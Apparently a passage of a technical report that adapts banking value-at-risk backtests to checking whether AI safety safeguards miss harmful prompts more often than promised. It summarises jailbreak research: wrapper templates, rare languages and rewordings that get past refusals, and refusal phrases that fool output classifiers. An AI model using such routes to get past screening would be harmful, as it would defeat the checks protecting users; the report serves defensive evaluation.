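|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 9% | 19% | 38% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 45% | 89% | 95% |
| 2,500 | 62% | 75% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The one-sided test is better at detecting excess misses because none of its 5% false-alarm rate is used on records with too few. But the number of misses expected at the promised rate matters most. If the developer promised a 2% miss rate and the record contained 1,000 harmful attempts, Kupiec's test would detect a true rate of 4% about 96% of the time and a true rate of 3% slightly more than half the time. If the promised rate were 0.1% and the true rate were double that, 1,000 attempts would reveal the difference only 14% of the time. To expect 20 misses, as in the first case, the developer would need 20,000 harmful attempts, each with a reliable label.

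Patterns in the order of misses can be even harder to detect. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated a common bank method that sets each day's VaR from the previous 250 days and so reacts slowly when markets become volatile. They modelled the profits and losses on four real trading desks and tested 1% VaR forecasts at the 10% significance level. For the first desk, with 1,000 days of data, Kupiec's test rejected the forecasts 2.5% of the time, Christoffersen's joint test 17% and the five-lag Ljung–Box test 52%. Kupiec's test rarely rejected them because the method gets the average number of misses about right and is wrong only in their timing. For the third desk, the joint test rejected the forecasts 4% of the time and the Ljung–Box test 15%. A regression test that also used the size of each day's forecast did best, with rejection rates of 62% for the first desk and 53% for the third. Even with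 1,500 days of data, the joint test rejected the first desk's forecasts only 20% of the time.

Pajhede's simulations suggest that even a test built for the right pattern needs a lot of data. When the violation rate was 1% normally and 3% for five days after each violation, every test detected the pattern less than half the time with 1,000 observations. The pattern in the running log is easy to detect because the miss rate after a miss is more than eleven times the rate after a stopped attempt. A safeguard whose miss rate only doubled after each miss could pass all these tests on a log of the same length.

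When misses are rare, the chi-squared critical values are also unreliable. A test at the 10% level should reject 10% of accurate forecasts, but Berkowitz and colleagues found that, with 250 days and a 1% VaR, one of the gap tests rejected 53% and the one-lag Ljung–Box test rejected 2.5%. More data or a higher miss rate does not always help, since Christoffersen's joint test rejected 21% with 1,000 days and a 5% VaR. Pajhede, testing at the 5% level with a 1% VaR, found that the same joint test rejected 1.1% of accurate forecasts after 500 days and 3.3% after 5,000. Some tests may be impossible to compute. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated samples with 250 days and a 1% VaR, and about three in ten had too few misses to fit the Weibull curve.

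The chi-squared approximation can be far off. In the running log, the one-lag Ljung–Box statistic is about 52. The chi-squared table gives a chance of less than one in a trillion for a value that large, while the exact calculation from the number of adjacent pairs gave four in a million. Both lead to rejection here, but a similar error near the critical value would change the result.

Simulation removes the problem. The developer simulates, say, 9,999 records of 1,000 attempts, giving every attempt an independent 2% chance of getting through, and calculates the chosen statistic for each record. If 99 of the simulated values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (99 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 1%. Ties are common because the counts are small whole numbers, so the usual procedure breaks them with random numbers. To test the order alone, the developer can instead shuffle the real log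 many times, which keeps the 28 misses and changes only their positions.

Pajhede advises using simulated critical values in practice, and they are quick to compute. On an ordinary notebook computer in 2014, Ziggel and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in less than five seconds for most tests and in under half a minute for the slowest. The chi-squared table is also safe in some cases, though not for a promised miss rate of 2% or less on a log of 1,000 attempts. With a promised miss rate of 5% and at least 500 attempts, Pajhede's tests that look back five or more attempts rejected between 4.9% and 5.4% of accurate forecasts when using the table, close to the intended 5%. Simulation corrects only the rate of false rejections and cannot give a test more power than the data support.

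### Checking after every attempt

All these tests assume that the developer checks the results once, after a number of attempts fixed in advance. Somebody running a live safeguard will want to check continually. But a developer who repeats Kupiec's test after every attempt and stops at the first rejection will eventually reject the promised miss rate even if it is correct, because each test is another chance for bad luck to cause a rejection.

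E-values allow continuous checking. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. For a safeguard, I_t/p is an e-value for the hypothesis that the chance of a miss is at most p, where I_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a stopped attempt. With p = 0.02, I_t/p is 50 for a miss and 0 for a stopped attempt, so if the chance of a miss is at most 2%, its expected value is at most 0.02 × 50 = 1.

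An e-value can be thought of as the payout of a bet. Somebody who doubts the promise starts with a capital of 1 and, before each attempt, stakes a share λ_t of it on a miss. A miss pays 50 times the stake, and a stopped attempt loses it. The capital after attempt t is

M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 − λ_t + λ_t × I_t/p).

If the promise holds, every such bet is fair or unfavourable, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, also implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the betting goes on. The doubter can therefore check after every attempt and reject the promise as soon as the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) emphasises that the data points need not be independent or identically distributed, which helps when the traffic keeps changing.

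A doubter who always stakes 1% of their capital multiplies it by 1.49 on each miss and by 0.99 on each stopped attempt. After the 28 misses and 972 stopped attempts in the running log, their capital has grown by a factor of 1.49^28 × 0.99^972, or about 4.0. The best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, would give only 4.3, which is the likelihood ratio from Kupiec's test and is well below 20.

The stake may depend on anything known before the attempt, so the doubter can also bet on the order of the misses. Suppose the doubter stakes a tenth of the capital straight after a miss and nothing at other times. Each bet then multiplies the capital by 5.9 if the attempt is a miss and by 0.9 if it is stopped. The log allows 28 such bets, of which 7 win, so the capital ends at 5.9^7 × 0.9^21, or about 27,000. It would have passed 20 by the third win at the latest, since 5.9^3 × 0.9^21 is 22.5 even with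 all 21 losses coming first. The developer would therefore have had good evidence against the promise by the third of the seven adjacent pairs of misses.

This works only if the doubter fixes the rule in advance, because someone who has already read the log could find a rule that wins on it, whatever the record. A doubter who is unsure which rule to use can split the starting capital among several and add up the results, and the bet is still valid. The doubter also can't raise the stake after a miss until the developer's review finds it, so a slow review slows the order bet.

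The freedom to stop at any time can also make the test slow. If the true rate is 4% and the doubter uses the best fixed stake for that rate, the capital takes roughly 400 harmful attempts on average to reach 20. At a true rate of 3%, it takes roughly 1,400. A poorly chosen stake takes longer, and the best stake depends on the true rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Oestmann and Dickhaus note that the threshold of 1/α often makes the test very conservative in practice, so users consider other thresholds.

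Most research on e-backtesting tests forecasts of expected shortfall, the average size of the losses in the tail beyond the VaR, which is harder than counting misses. Bank regulators now rely on this measure, and testing it normally requires a VaR forecast as well. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, develop tests that use only the losses and the shortfall forecasts, and still limit false rejections at any stopping time under their assumptions. A safeguard's hit sequence doesn't need these methods, because each outcome is only a 0 or a 1.

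### Deciding in advance what a result will lead to

A test result is of little use if the developer can decide afterwards that it didn't matter. Bank regulators decide in advance what consequences follow from the number of misses. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the days, out of 250 trading days, on which a bank's loss exceeded its 99% value at risk (VaR). They then place the total in one of three zones, often compared to a traffic light.

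| Zone | Violations | Capital multiplier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Generally none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | Higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Automatic increase, or loss of the right to use the model |

The bank must also document and explain every violation. A day on which it fails to produce a VaR or a profit figure counts as a violation. A developer could similarly count every harmful attempt made while the safeguard is switched off as a miss.

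The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* uses three zones because moving a single cut-off to reject fewer accurate models also means accepting more inaccurate ones. With a cut-off at five violations, supervisors would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models. They would also accept 12.8% of models with a true violation rate of 3%, and 43.9% of those with a true rate of 2%, which is twice the rate the bank had promised. The amber zone starts at the lowest count for which an accurate model would have that many violations or fewer at least 95% of the time, and the red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%. A count in the amber zone could come from a good model or a bad one, and the guidance tells supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information before they act.

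The size of the penalty is also based on the correction the model would need. Five violations in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses followed a normal distribution, multiplying the VaR by about 1.14 would raise coverage to 99%, and the step from 1.50 to 1.70 is an increase of 13%. The Committee chose the increments partly to account for real losses, which have fatter tails and may need a larger correction.

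For the running log, with a promised rate of 2% and 1,000 attempts, the same percentages would start the amber zone at 28 misses and the red zone at 38. The log has 28 misses, so it is just inside the amber zone. A developer might have committed in advance to explain every miss if the count reached amber and to withdraw the affected capability if it reached red. Explaining the misses here would probably have uncovered the seven pairs of adjacent misses, which the count doesn't reflect. A better scheme would also attach a consequence to the order of the misses, for example by requiring an investigation whenever the capital of an agreed betting rule passes 20.

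Fixing rules in advance doesn't guarantee that people will enforce them. Regulators set aside the violations of early 2020, and developers might be just as tempted to call a wave of successful attacks exceptional.

### Tests on real safeguards

A literature search found no study that had run Kupiec's or Christoffersen's tests on the log of an AI safeguard. The results above on their power come from simulated or real bank data, so how well the tests would work on real attacks is unknown.

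Published evaluations of safeguards would allow only the first of the tests. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a typical example, reports that a screening system missed 6 of 369 harmful inputs, or 1.6%, and gives significance tests that compare the system with other screening methods. With so few inputs, Kupiec's test would accept any promised miss rate between about 0.7% and 3.2%. The independence test would be meaningless because the order of the items in a test set is arbitrary.

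## Testing whether features of a prompt predict a miss

A test set in arbitrary order can't be used to find runs of misses, but it can show whether some kinds of prompt get through more often than others. The standard test for this also comes from banking. Engle and Manganelli, who devised the VaR model that picks its figure at random, pointed out that no test of the hit sequence alone could reject it. Their dynamic quantile test therefore also uses other information that the forecaster had.

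### Regressing misses on a feature

The test starts from I_t − p, the outcome minus the promised rate. With p = 0.02, this is 0.98 for a miss and −0.02 for a stopped attempt. If the promise holds, its expected value is zero whatever the defender knew beforehand, so nothing in the information set can help to predict it. To check, the developer fits a regression

I_t − p = b_0 + b_1 x_1t + … + b_k x_kt + error,

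where x_1t to x_kt are features of attempt t that the defender could have known before the outcome. Under the promise every coefficient is zero, including the constant b_0, since a constant above zero would mean that the safeguard misses too much overall. Write X for the table of features, with a column of ones for the constant, and b for the list of estimated coefficients. The statistic is

DQ = b′X′Xb / [p(1 − p)].

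In a long record in which the promise holds, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attempts in the running log have a feature the developer chose in advance, such as being written in a language that is rare in the training data.

| Attempts | Number | Misses at the promised rate | Actual misses | Share missed |
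|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 200 | 4 | 16 | 8% |
| Without it | 800 | 16 | 12 | 1.5% |

The constant is 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005, and the coefficient of the feature is 0.08 − 0.015 = 0.065. With a single yes-or-no feature, the matrix formula reduces to a sum over the two groups:

DQ = [(16 − 4)²/200 + (12 − 16)²/800] / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.74 / 0.0196 = 37.8.

The statistic of 37.8 is far above 5.99, the critical value for two coefficients, so the log fails the test. A regression on the constant alone would give 3.3, below its critical value of 3.84. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that this reduced version tests the same thing as Kupiec's count. Nearly all of the 37.8 therefore comes from the feature.

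The chi-squared table is unreliable here, as it was for the order of misses. It gives a probability of about six in a billion for a statistic this large, while an exact calculation gives about three in a million for 16 or more misses in 200 attempts at the promised rate. A logistic regression, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, gives a likelihood ratio statistic of 22.2 for the same data. *Measurement of Common Risk Factors* (2017) uses this logistic version for VaR forecasts and takes its critical values from simulation, which is safer when misses are few.

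Engle and Manganelli tried the test on 500 days of returns for General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 index. Their regression included the VaR forecast, which is how the test catches the random model, and whether each of the last four days had been a violation. Two of their 1% forecasts, one for General Motors and one for the S&P 500, each had six violations where five were expected. The first passed with a p-value of 0.93, and the second failed with a p-value of 0.0035. Both p-values are rough because each rests on only six violations, but a count alone could not have distinguished the forecasts. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports a similar case in which a 1% forecast passed Christoffersen's joint test over 572 days (p = 0.137) and failed the dynamic quantile test (p = 0.017).

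In a safeguard, the screening classifier's own score is the natural counterpart of the VaR forecast. An outside auditor could also run the test without knowing how the safeguard works, because it requires only the log and the promised rate.

Small differences between groups are hard to detect. If the true miss rate were 4% with the feature and 1.5% without it, the overall rate would be exactly the promised 2%, and the test would detect the difference in a log of 1,000 attempts only about half the time. A developer who tests 20 irrelevant and unrelated features separately, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing all 20 together in one regression avoids this problem but raises the critical value to 32.7, so the test can easily fail to detect a weak effect of one feature.

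Betting against the promise also works with features. Suppose a doubter decides in advance to stake 2% of their capital on every attempt with the feature and nothing on the others. Each bet multiplies the capital by 1.98 after a miss and by 0.98 after a stopped attempt. After the log's 16 misses and 184 stopped attempts with the feature, the doubter has 1.98^16 × 0.98^184, or about 1,360 times the original capital. Rejecting the promise required only 20 times, and the doubter didn't have to know how large the feature's effect was.

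### Replacing the regression with a classifier

A regression works for a short list of features, but a prompt may be risky because of a combination of words that nobody thought to list. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead use a machine-learning classifier to look for patterns that predict a miss. They developed the method for conformal prediction, but it requires only a promised probability and a record of outcomes, so it also applies to safeguards.

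The developer trains a classifier on part of the log to estimate h(x), the chance that a prompt x gets through. The rest of the log then serves to compare these estimates with the forecast of somebody who always answers p. The average difference in their errors is the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT:

ERT(h) = average of [loss(p, I_t) − loss(h(x_t), I_t)].

The loss has to be proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, as it does with squared error. If every prompt has a miss probability of p, a classifier can do better than always predicting p only by luck. A classifier that does better by more than luck on data it has not seen therefore shows that conditional coverage fails. A classifier that does no better doesn't show that conditional coverage holds, since a better classifier might have succeeded. Braun and colleagues show that any classifier's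 expected gain is a lower bound on the true violation.

The two tests are closely related. In the running log, always forecasting 2% gives a total squared error of 27.28. Forecasting 8% for attempts with the feature and 1.5% for the rest reduces it to 26.54. The difference of 0.74 also appears in the calculation of DQ, because the dynamic quantile statistic is the regression's reduction in squared error divided by p(1 − p). But the regression is fitted and tested on the same attempts, so it can never do worse than the constant, and the critical value has to allow for this. No table gives the allowance for a classifier with millions of parameters, which could memorise the 28 misses, but none is needed if the classifier is tested on new attempts.

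Braun and colleagues recommend a version of the loss that estimates the average distance between the true probability and the promised one. If the observed shares in the log are taken as the true probabilities, this distance is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 percentage points. It is easier to estimate than the squared version because the classifier only has to predict whether each prompt's true probability is above or below p. It can also be split by direction. Prompts that the safeguard misses more often than promised contribute 1.2 points, which are the only safety problem, and prompts that it misses less often than promised contribute 0.4.

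In one simulation by Braun and colleagues, a 90% promise held on average, but the true probability for a given case depended strongly on one of eight features and was off by an average of 9.8 points. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier method estimated this error at 9.1 points. The usual method, which sorts similar cases into groups and checks each group's rate, estimated 1.6 points, close to the 1.4 it gave when nothing was wrong. The classifier method would probably work less well on a safeguard's log, because a 2% miss rate gives it only 30 failures in 1,500 cases to learn from, compared with about 150 for a 90% promise. For text, Braun and colleagues suggest choosing a classifier that does well on established text benchmarks.

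How the developer divides the log matters as much as the classifier. The usual procedure is to split the log at random into five parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the other four. If the log contains 25 versions of one harmful request, some will end up in the training data and some in the test data, and the classifier can do well by recognising the request. All versions of a request therefore have to stay on the same side of the split, and so do all attacks in the same family, meaning those that use one method. A classifier trained on 100 successes of one method may predict that method's next success very well and still be unable to predict whether a new method will succeed. Luo and colleagues cite research in which detectors scored 8 to 16.5 AUROC points higher when their test data came from the same sources as their training data.

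A random split also lets the classifier learn from Friday's misses before predicting Wednesday's. Accurate predictions would then show that the miss rate depends on the prompt, but not that the defender could have known this in advance. To show that, the developer has to train on earlier attempts and test on later ones.

### A harmfulness score that ranks successful attacks last

Many defenders already score how harmful a prompt is, and such a score looks ideal for predicting misses. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues audited one that comes from inside the target model, the model that would have to refuse. They measured the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input, at a fixed place before the user's text. A classifier trained on 2,000 labelled prompts turned these measurements into a score between 0 and 1 before the model had produced any answer.

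The experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and a "wrapped" version with added text of the kind people use to get past refusals. The wrappers came from five families, balanced between harmful and harmless requests so that the presence of a wrapper did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every prompt, and an automated judge labelled the answers. This design makes it possible to test separately whether a score ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones and whether the same score ranks harmful prompts that get past the model's refusals above those that don't.

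Wrapping raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 in 100. The score's AUROC for detecting harmful intent was 0.936 on plain prompts and 0.803 on wrapped ones. But its AUROC for predicting which wrapped harmful prompts would succeed was the 0.220 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that successful attacks mostly scored lower than failed ones.

Luo and colleagues turned the score into a filter, with thresholds meant to block 5% or 10% of harmless prompts. The filter blocked 5.7% and 11.1%, respectively.

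| Harmless prompts blocked | Failed attacks stopped (of 73) | Successful attacks stopped (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 31 (42.5%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| 11.1% | 59 (80.8%) | 8 (29.6%) |

At the looser setting, 31 of the 35 attacks that the filter stopped would have failed anyway. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer was 27% overall and 35.4% among those the filter let through, so a prompt that passed was, if anything, more likely to draw one. The filter still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have for the same disruption to harmless users. In the audit's breakdown, the reversed ranking accounted for only 24% of the successful attacks that got past the looser filter, while 53% came from prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper.

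The measurements inside the model contained the information that the score lacked. Luo and colleagues trained a second readout on the same measurements, using the outcome as the label. It predicted which wrapped attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.930 when all versions of a request were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.875 when the whole wrapper family was also held out. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests that don't follow set templates, its AUROC was 0.725 after training on other prompts from the same collection. A simple model that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651 there. The new readout cut the rate of harmful answers among admitted prompts to 6.2% when used as a filter that blocked the same number of attacks as the original.

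One score can be good at recognising harmful prompts and bad at recognising the attacks that succeed, because the two AUROCs compare different groups of prompts. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0.2, every successful attack 0.5 and every failed attack 0.9. The score then separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but ranks every successful attack below every failed one, with an AUROC of 0. We should expect roughly this pattern if the model refuses when it detects harm. The attacks it detects most easily get a high score and a refusal, while those it only partly detects get a middling score and an answer. In the audit, wrapping lowered the scores of harmful prompts by 0.26 more than those of harmless ones, which fits this account. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis, since their data don't identify the cause.

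If the explanation is right, a filter whose score resembles the model's internal measure of harm would tend to fail on the same prompts as the model's refusals, so it would add less protection than its accuracy suggests. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained classifier in the audit, didn't show the reversal, but it predicted outcomes on the wrapped prompts only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.507. It did somewhat better on WildJailbreak, at 0.625.

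It is less certain how far the result extends. Across 23 combinations of other target models and seven published attack methods, the harmfulness score never ranked successes reliably above failures, and in about half it ranked them reliably below. However, the combinations all use the same 200 requests, and the audit estimates that they provide only as much evidence as about 2.5 independent experiments. A different judge found 14 successes where the first had found 27. With the new labels, the harmfulness score's AUROC stayed at 0.220, while the outcome-trained readout's fell from 0.930 to 0.883. It was also no longer clear that the readout captured anything beyond which wrapper families worked best. The harmfulness score's reversed ranking is therefore better established than the readout's ability to predict which attacks succeed.

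### Prediction fails on new methods of attack

A larger study gives reason to doubt that a predictor trained on past attacks would work on future ones, though the 0.875 on unseen wrapper families suggests it might. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods against each of five small open models. They trained classifiers to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer from its internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written a word. Half of the examples in each dataset were successful attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

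When the test data contained the same methods as the training data, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then held out the most successful methods one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of classifier. The highest figures all came from one model with little safety training. Excluding that model, the range was 41% to 64%. The classifiers did worse than guessing on some methods, and more complicated classifiers did not reliably help.

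The studies' results may differ partly because they measured success differently. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so it can fall when a new attack method shifts all the scores, even if the classifier still ranks the prompts well. Such shifts don't affect AUROC. But it probably matters more how much the new attacks differed from the ones used in training. The five families in the August 2026 audit were all templates placed around the same requests, and Luo and colleagues say they don't claim transfer between fundamentally different kinds of attack. Kirch and colleagues held out methods from a much more varied collection and concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that there might be a universal feature their classifiers couldn't find.

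Together, the two results mean that a defender can often predict from the prompt when a known method will cause a miss, and perhaps when a close relative of that method will. But a good test score on known methods is no evidence about an unfamiliar one. An ERT computed with random splits would look impressive in both studies, and only one that holds out whole methods would have revealed the weakness.

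### Wording, content and language

Both studies depend on access to the model's internal state, which only its developer has unless the model is open. But some useful features are visible to anyone who can read the prompt.

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, studied how much small changes in wording affect refusals. He took about 65 cybersecurity requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, had each refused. He reworded each request 25 times without changing what it asked for and graded the 3,274 answers by hand. GPT-4.1 gave at least some of the harmful content in 5.3% of its answers, and GPT-4o in 4.4%.

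The successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every rewording had had the same independent chance of success, about 74% of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 67% of those to GPT-4o would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, but only 32% and 28% did. A defender who knew which requests had already succeeded once could therefore have predicted many of the other successes.

Whether a request succeeded depended more on its content than on its wording. Requests for the text of ransom notes succeeded in 24% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 16% with GPT-4o, and requests for working malware never succeeded with either. One plausible reason for the difference is that a threatening letter resembles ordinary writing more than malware resembles ordinary code. The style of rewording had a statistically detectable but small effect. Heverin sorted the requests into categories by keyword, and there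 were so few that a category may contain only a handful. The ranking of categories is therefore less certain than the finding that successes were concentrated in certain requests.

The effect of language is larger and is supported by more data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models on the same harmful requests in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language. They sorted the languages by their share of public web text.

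| Languages | Examples | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with the most text | English, German, Chinese | 87.9% |
| 7 in the middle | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| 6 with the least text | Swahili, Khmer, Yoruba | 43.9% |

The share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse thus rose from 12% to 56%. Some of the answers may be too poor to do any harm, so the rate of harmful answers could be lower. The gap varied a lot by model. In the languages with the least text, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests and Qwen 28.8%. Any of the tests above would detect differences of this size in a log of a few hundred attempts.

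Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the models failed to refuse because they didn't understand the requests well enough to recognise them as harmful. They computed a harmfulness score from the models' internal state, using only data from the languages with the most text, and applied it to the others. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models seldom refused. But in the languages with the least text, harmful prompts scored lower and so were less likely to reach the range in which the models refuse. Artificially raising the internal signal restored many of the refusals.

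This fits the explanation of the August 2026 audit. In both cases a model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the harmful requests it answered tended to be those with a weaker signal. It also suggests moving the threshold, which is easier than retraining the model. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, Aziz and colleagues adjusted the threshold and strengthened the signal whenever a prompt passed it. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5, but many harmful requests were still answered. Some prompts drew no refusal even after the signal had been strengthened, so those failures must have another cause.

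### Phrases that mislead a screening classifier

The evidence so far concerns a model's own refusals, but screening classifiers can also depend on features unrelated to harm. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some classifiers that read the model's answer pass a harmful answer if refusal language is added to it.

The researchers tested nine classifiers from six families. For each harmful answer in the test set, they recorded whether adding any of three refusal phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. They repeated this with three neutral sentences as a control. The worst classifier changed its verdict on 37.7% of harmful answers with the refusal phrases and on 0.7% with the neutral sentences. Two others trained on similar data changed their verdicts on 21.7% and 16.0%, compared with about 5% and 6% for the controls. Where a family included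 a large and a small classifier, the refusal phrases usually changed the small one's verdicts more often.

The training data is the likely cause. One widely used dataset contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, none of which is labeled "harmful". A classifier trained on it can score well by learning that refusals are safe and ignoring the rest of the answer. Two classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe answers hardly reacted to the phrases more than to the controls. These are different products, so other differences could have contributed, but the result is consistent with this explanation.

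Feng and colleagues then identified a small number of internal components that responded to the phrases, and suppressed them. This reduced the average share of changed verdicts across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary answers. The fix also worked on a dataset they had not used to find the components.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed this weakness, because few answers in ordinary test sets combine a refusal with harmful content. The weakness is also a reason not to grade a log with the same kind of classifier that serves as the safeguard. If both have learned the same shortcut, the grader will mark those misses as successes.

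### Asking the model whether it will refuse

A model might be the best judge of what it will refuse. Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and the large open model Llama 3.1 405B. He wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include its prediction.

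The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama. In most of its errors, Llama predicted a refusal but then answered the request. But many of the requests were easy to predict. A model that always refuses clearly harmful requests and always answers safe ones can score well by predicting just that. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests where a model's behaviour varied between paraphrases.

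The requests that matter most for safety are those that a model should refuse but sometimes doesn't. The closest match in the study is the "likely harmful" class, one step below the worst. Gondil gives a refusal rate of 57% for these requests, so always predicting a refusal would have been wrong 43% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 20.7% of the time when predicting its own behaviour. Its predictions were clearly more informative than a constant forecast, though far less so than its overall accuracy of 93% suggests.

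Confidence helped predict errors for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence on 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those, so a developer could send the remaining 15% to a stricter check. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence, and GPT-5.2 gave full confidence on 80% of the requests it got wrong. A developer would therefore need to check a model's confidence against its actual behaviour before relying on it.

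None of this involved anyone trying to deceive the model. An attack that hides a request's purpose from the model when it answers may well also hide it when the model makes its prediction, and the model would then predict with high confidence that helping is right. The study didn't test this, but it would be easy to do so by adding a model's predictions to the regression as a feature and including disguised requests in the log.

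### What a failed test calls for

Before changing the safeguard, the developer should have people grade a sample from each group to check whether the grader caused the difference.

Failing the test also doesn't mean that a safeguard is worse than one that passes. A safeguard that misses 2% of every kind of attempt passes against a promise of 2%. The safeguard in the earlier example fails against the same promise because it misses 4% of attempts in a scarce language, but it misses only 0.25% of the rest and half as many overall. In their comparison of VaR models, Dimitriadis and Puke calculated how much a simple correction of the forecasts would reduce each model's error. The most informative model had failed the calibration test, but its error would fall from 4.02 to 3.75. The least informative model had passed, and its error would fall only from 5.11 to 5.04. Discarding the model that failed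 would have been a mistake, because a simple correction could fix its fault but couldn't supply the information the other model lacked.

Some safeguards are easier to correct than others. In the evidence on languages, the safeguard still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones and only the threshold is wrong for one group, so a few dozen labelled examples may be enough to correct it. No threshold would have helped in the August 2026 audit, because failed attacks scored higher for harmfulness than successful ones. The developer would need a new score trained on outcomes and would have to retrain it as attack methods change. A classifier that depends on an irrelevant phrase needs better training data or a repair to the classifier itself. If the group with the feature has fewer misses than promised, the developer may be able to loosen the threshold for that group and block fewer harmless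 users.

In the running log, lowering the miss rate among attempts with the feature from 8% to 1.5%, the rate among the others, would prevent 13 of the 28 misses and bring the overall rate to 1.5%. The developer can't use the same log to show that the repair worked, because it already used that log to find the fault. To reject the old rate of 8% at the 5% level, the developer needs at least 36 new attempts with the feature and no misses among them. To show at the same level that the group's rate is now below the promised 2%, it needs at least 149, again with no misses.

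## Testing whether the miss rate changes over time

A repair that works in March may no longer work in September. The developer needs a dated log to test for such changes. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift however researchers split it, and that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis.

### A slow rise and a sudden jump

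Suppose a developer promises a miss rate of 2% and logs 500 harmful attempts a month for ten months. At that rate, the safeguard would miss about 10 attempts a month. Here are two invented records with 100 misses each.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Jump | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

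Both records have exactly the promised average miss rate, so both pass Kupiec's test. A test that compares neighbouring attempts wouldn't help much either, because it rarely detects misses that cluster loosely over a long stretch.

The simplest test for time compares the months with the promise. If month b has x_b misses in n_b attempts, the statistic is

sum over months of (x_b − n_b p)² / [n_b p(1 − p)].

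This is the dynamic quantile statistic with months in place of prompt features. The developer can also test for a straight-line trend by adding the date to the regression as a number, or for a step change at some event by adding a variable that is 0 before the event and 1 after it.

| Test | Critical value | Slow rise | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate months | 18.3 | 33.7 | 36.7 |
| Trend | 5.99 | 33.7 | 27.8 |
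| Step after month 5 | 5.99 | 25.5 | 36.7 |

Both records fail every test, but the trend fully accounts for the departure from the promised miss rate in the slow rise, and the step fully accounts for it in the jump. If one regression included both the trend and the step, the one that fits better would leave nothing for the other to explain. Real logs are noisier. If the miss rate rose steadily from 1.5% to 2.5% over the ten months, the trend test would detect the rise only about 28% of the time, and the test comparing the ten months would detect it about 15% of the time.

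In the slow rise, a defender who used each month's count to forecast the next would be off by only two misses a month. In the jump record, the same method would be exactly right in every month except the sixth, when the forecast would be 4 misses and the actual count would be 16. To predict that jump, the defender would have needed to know beforehand that something was about to change.

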